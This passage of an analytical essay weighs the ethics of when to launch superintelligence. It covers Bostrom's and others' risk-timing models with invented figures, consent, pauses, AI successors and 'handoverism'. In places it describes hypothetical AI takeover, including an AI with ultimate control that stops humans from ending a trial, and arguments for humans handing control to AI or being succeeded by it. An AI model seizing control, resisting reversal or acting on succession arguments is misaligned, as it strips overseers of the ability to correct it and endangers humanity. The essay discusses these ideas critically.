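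An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income. The planner multiplies people's eventual wellbeing by their chance of surviving to enjoy it. If η is 1, she runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total risk of 33%. If η is 2, she stops after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%, because people who are already comfortable gain little from further growth and would still risk extinction.

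The number of later people makes no difference in this example, since all of them get the higher income if humanity survives. But if living standards will eventually level off whatever we do, later generations gain little from faster growth now, so counting them is a reason for more caution.

Jones also finds that the planner should accept much more risk if AI reduces mortality. That matches Bostrom's result for existing people, but the conclusion is less clear on the total view, because if the Earth can support only a certain number of people at a time, longer lives mean fewer births and the total amount of life stays about the same.

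In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, which he later developed with Trammell, faster growth may protect later generations. A society in a time of perils can already build dangerous technology but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can shorten this period, which may improve humanity's chance of long-run survival even if it makes each year more dangerous.

For example, suppose the danger ends after 50 years of slow growth or 25 years of fast growth. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, the slow path carries a total risk of about 9.5%. The fast path is safer even if it raises the yearly risk to 0.3%, because the total is then about 7%.

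This argument suits dangers that add up year after year, such as the risk of nuclear war. It works less well for the launch of a superintelligence. That may be a single event whose risk depends on how well people have prepared, and an earlier launch leaves less time to prepare.

### Consent, and who should decide

In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and says he finds it abhorrent. Häggström is 58, so he has more to gain from an early launch than most younger people.

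He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study existing people first and leaving everyone else to future work. He calls the paper's statement that it takes only one perspective a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion. This criticism is partly unfair, since the paper's subtitle limits it to existing people and waiting for years is the best option in many of its tables. But Bostrom also concludes that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, which is right only if we ignore the people who would never be born.

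Surgeons also need their patient's consent. Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, although a launch could kill billions of people who never agreed to it. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and suggests that developers should need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. That would protect people alive today much better than leaving the decision to a company, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone considered later generations, who can't vote.

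But voters might consider them. Häggström argues that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question absurd.

I think this is the best objection to the model, because it applies even if only existing people count. Many of them want their grandchildren to have children, or humanity to continue long after they die. Extinction would prevent what they want as well as shorten their lives.

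Bostrom does discuss concern for other people who are alive now. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still leaves out concern for people who don't exist yet.

The conflict between old and young is sharper if people consider only themselves. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. According to the formula, someone with 10 years left should want to launch after about four months, at a 48% risk. Someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. A healthy 20-year-old could reasonably wait even longer, because she is very unlikely to die in the next few decades.

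Bostrom argues that if we give extra weight to people who are worse off, we should generally launch superintelligence sooner, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose. He considers an opposing view that people who reach about seventy have had a full life, so it is worse for a young person to die early than for an old person to miss out on extra centuries. This view implies that we should wait much longer. He rejects it, partly because many old people value their remaining time highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

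The averages also don't show how deaths and benefits are distributed. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A launch that is certain to kill half of humanity therefore scores the same as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone. But four billion people would survive the first launch and could have descendants, while the second might end human history. If only rich people could afford the new medicine, the average might rise even though most people gained nothing.

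### If nobody ever builds it

A long delay could become permanent, which should also worry someone who holds the total view. If humanity needs superintelligence to settle space, never building it would lose most of the cosmic endowment, which could count as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could be delayed indefinitely if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. They may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then other young and healthy people will be in charge, with their own reasons to wait. This resembles Koopmans's paradox, in which every generation postpones consumption. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one dominant country or an international body controlled the timing.

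He lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, or the institutions needed to enforce a ban might grow into a totalitarian state. If computer chips kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended. He worries less about a leading developer slowing down voluntarily, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

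How much the risk of permanence should count against a ban depends partly on the value of a future without superintelligence. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a long ban would reduce it to 2% but has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. If we treat a future without superintelligence as worthless by comparison, the ban preserves 88% of the possible value in expectation, against 80% for launching now. The ban is worse only if its chance of becoming permanent is above about 18%. If a good future on Earth without superintelligence would be worth half as much as the best future, that threshold rises to about 38%.

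The argument against never building superintelligence is therefore a weak argument against waiting to build it. It also depends on superintelligence being necessary to settle space. Humans with much better medicine and ordinary automation might eventually do so without it, though perhaps more slowly.

Current proposals differ in how long they would last. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an enforced global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, though Bostrom thinks they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits would let laboratories advance in steps once their safeguards were ready. Yonathan Arbel would give the government a right to pause AI instead of nationalising it.

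### Whether AI minds could be our heirs

Even a safe and well-timed launch of superintelligence would not settle whose future it would secure. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that nearly all the lives space could support would be those of simulated minds.

Hendrycks thinks valuing the future this way is dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he argues that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which is based on the total view. If AIs could get more pleasure than humans from the same amount of energy, the theory would favour giving the energy to the AIs, even if that left humans with none.

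The view he attacks starts from the reasonable idea that suffering is no less bad in a being made of silicon. If AIs can feel, it would be cruel to ignore them, and if they can live extremely well, it seems good for some of them to do so. Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman call digital minds that could gain much more from resources than we can "super-beneficiaries". They describe a compromise that gives these minds 99.99% of resources and humans the other 0.01%.

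Hendrycks compares giving humans a 0.01% share to keeping them in a terrarium. But by Ord's count of reachable galaxies, that share would be about two million galaxies, far more than humans have ever had. The greater difficulty is that humans would depend on much more powerful beings to respect their share.

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps nobody he names would endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. If the public voted to keep humans in control of society, and a few utilitarians at an AI company believed that AIs would create a much better future, they might release an AI capable of taking over and accept some risk that humans die out. He also points to a distinction that researchers at Bostrom's former institute sometimes drew between threats to intelligent life from Earth and threats to humans in particular. Replacing humans with happy AIs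 would be a disaster only in the second sense.

Total utilitarians would be making a serious mistake by their own standards if they replaced humans with AIs before learning whether AIs will be able to feel, which nobody yet knows. If a future of AI minds would be worth ten times as much as a human one when they can feel, and nothing when they can't, a utilitarian should prefer it only if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that they can. She could also wait and find out. By Ord's figures, a century of delay would put only about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of reach.

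But waiting doesn't remove Hendrycks's basic objection. If researchers eventually showed that AIs lived far better than we do, total utilitarianism could still imply that we should favour them over ourselves. Anyone who values human survival in itself, and not only for the wellbeing it produces, has a reason to reject that conclusion.

Some people favour AI successors for other reasons. Hendrycks describes accelerationists who want to maximise intelligence or think evolution makes our replacement inevitable. He quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton as saying "we should not resist succession". The researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. One researcher's estimates are weak evidence of how common such views are.

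Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do more of the research, the US government should block utilitarians' influence within AI companies. A government that excluded people because of their moral philosophy would itself be using a dangerous power. Rules about what companies may build would address the danger more directly, regardless of what their employees believed.

### Handing over control

In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, is too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

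Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He says this belief is mainstream among effective altruists but extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had denied that he or the company supports such a handover, but Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer that support from Amodei's writing.

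Giving an AI control is different from letting it replace us, because humans might live long and happy lives under its rule. Some people who expect a handover don't want one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. He thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that being ruled by it would be much better than everyone dying.

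Others defend a handover as desirable under the right conditions. According to Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that if a superintelligence were godlike in both intellect and benevolence, we should ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. We would seem to have little reason to overrule a being that really was wiser and kinder than us. But we would have to know that it was, and a mistake could be permanent.

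Teslo objects that even optimistic visions of AI rule leave little room for human self-determination. If people value making their own choices, a perfectly run world could still deprive them of something important. Later generations would also inherit a decision they had no part in and might be unable to reverse. A trial that people could end would avoid much of this problem, but an AI with ultimate control could stop them from ending it.

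Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the debate overlooks another kind of successor. Many people in Silicon Valley reject the idea that AIs should replace us, but want to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. Torres considers this a threat to humanity too, because these transformed people would replace our biological species. Hendrycks's eigenism gives less reason to object to this than to replacement by unfamiliar AIs. An uploaded woman who kept her memories, values and friendships would still have most of her old pattern, so by his formula her life could count almost as much as before.
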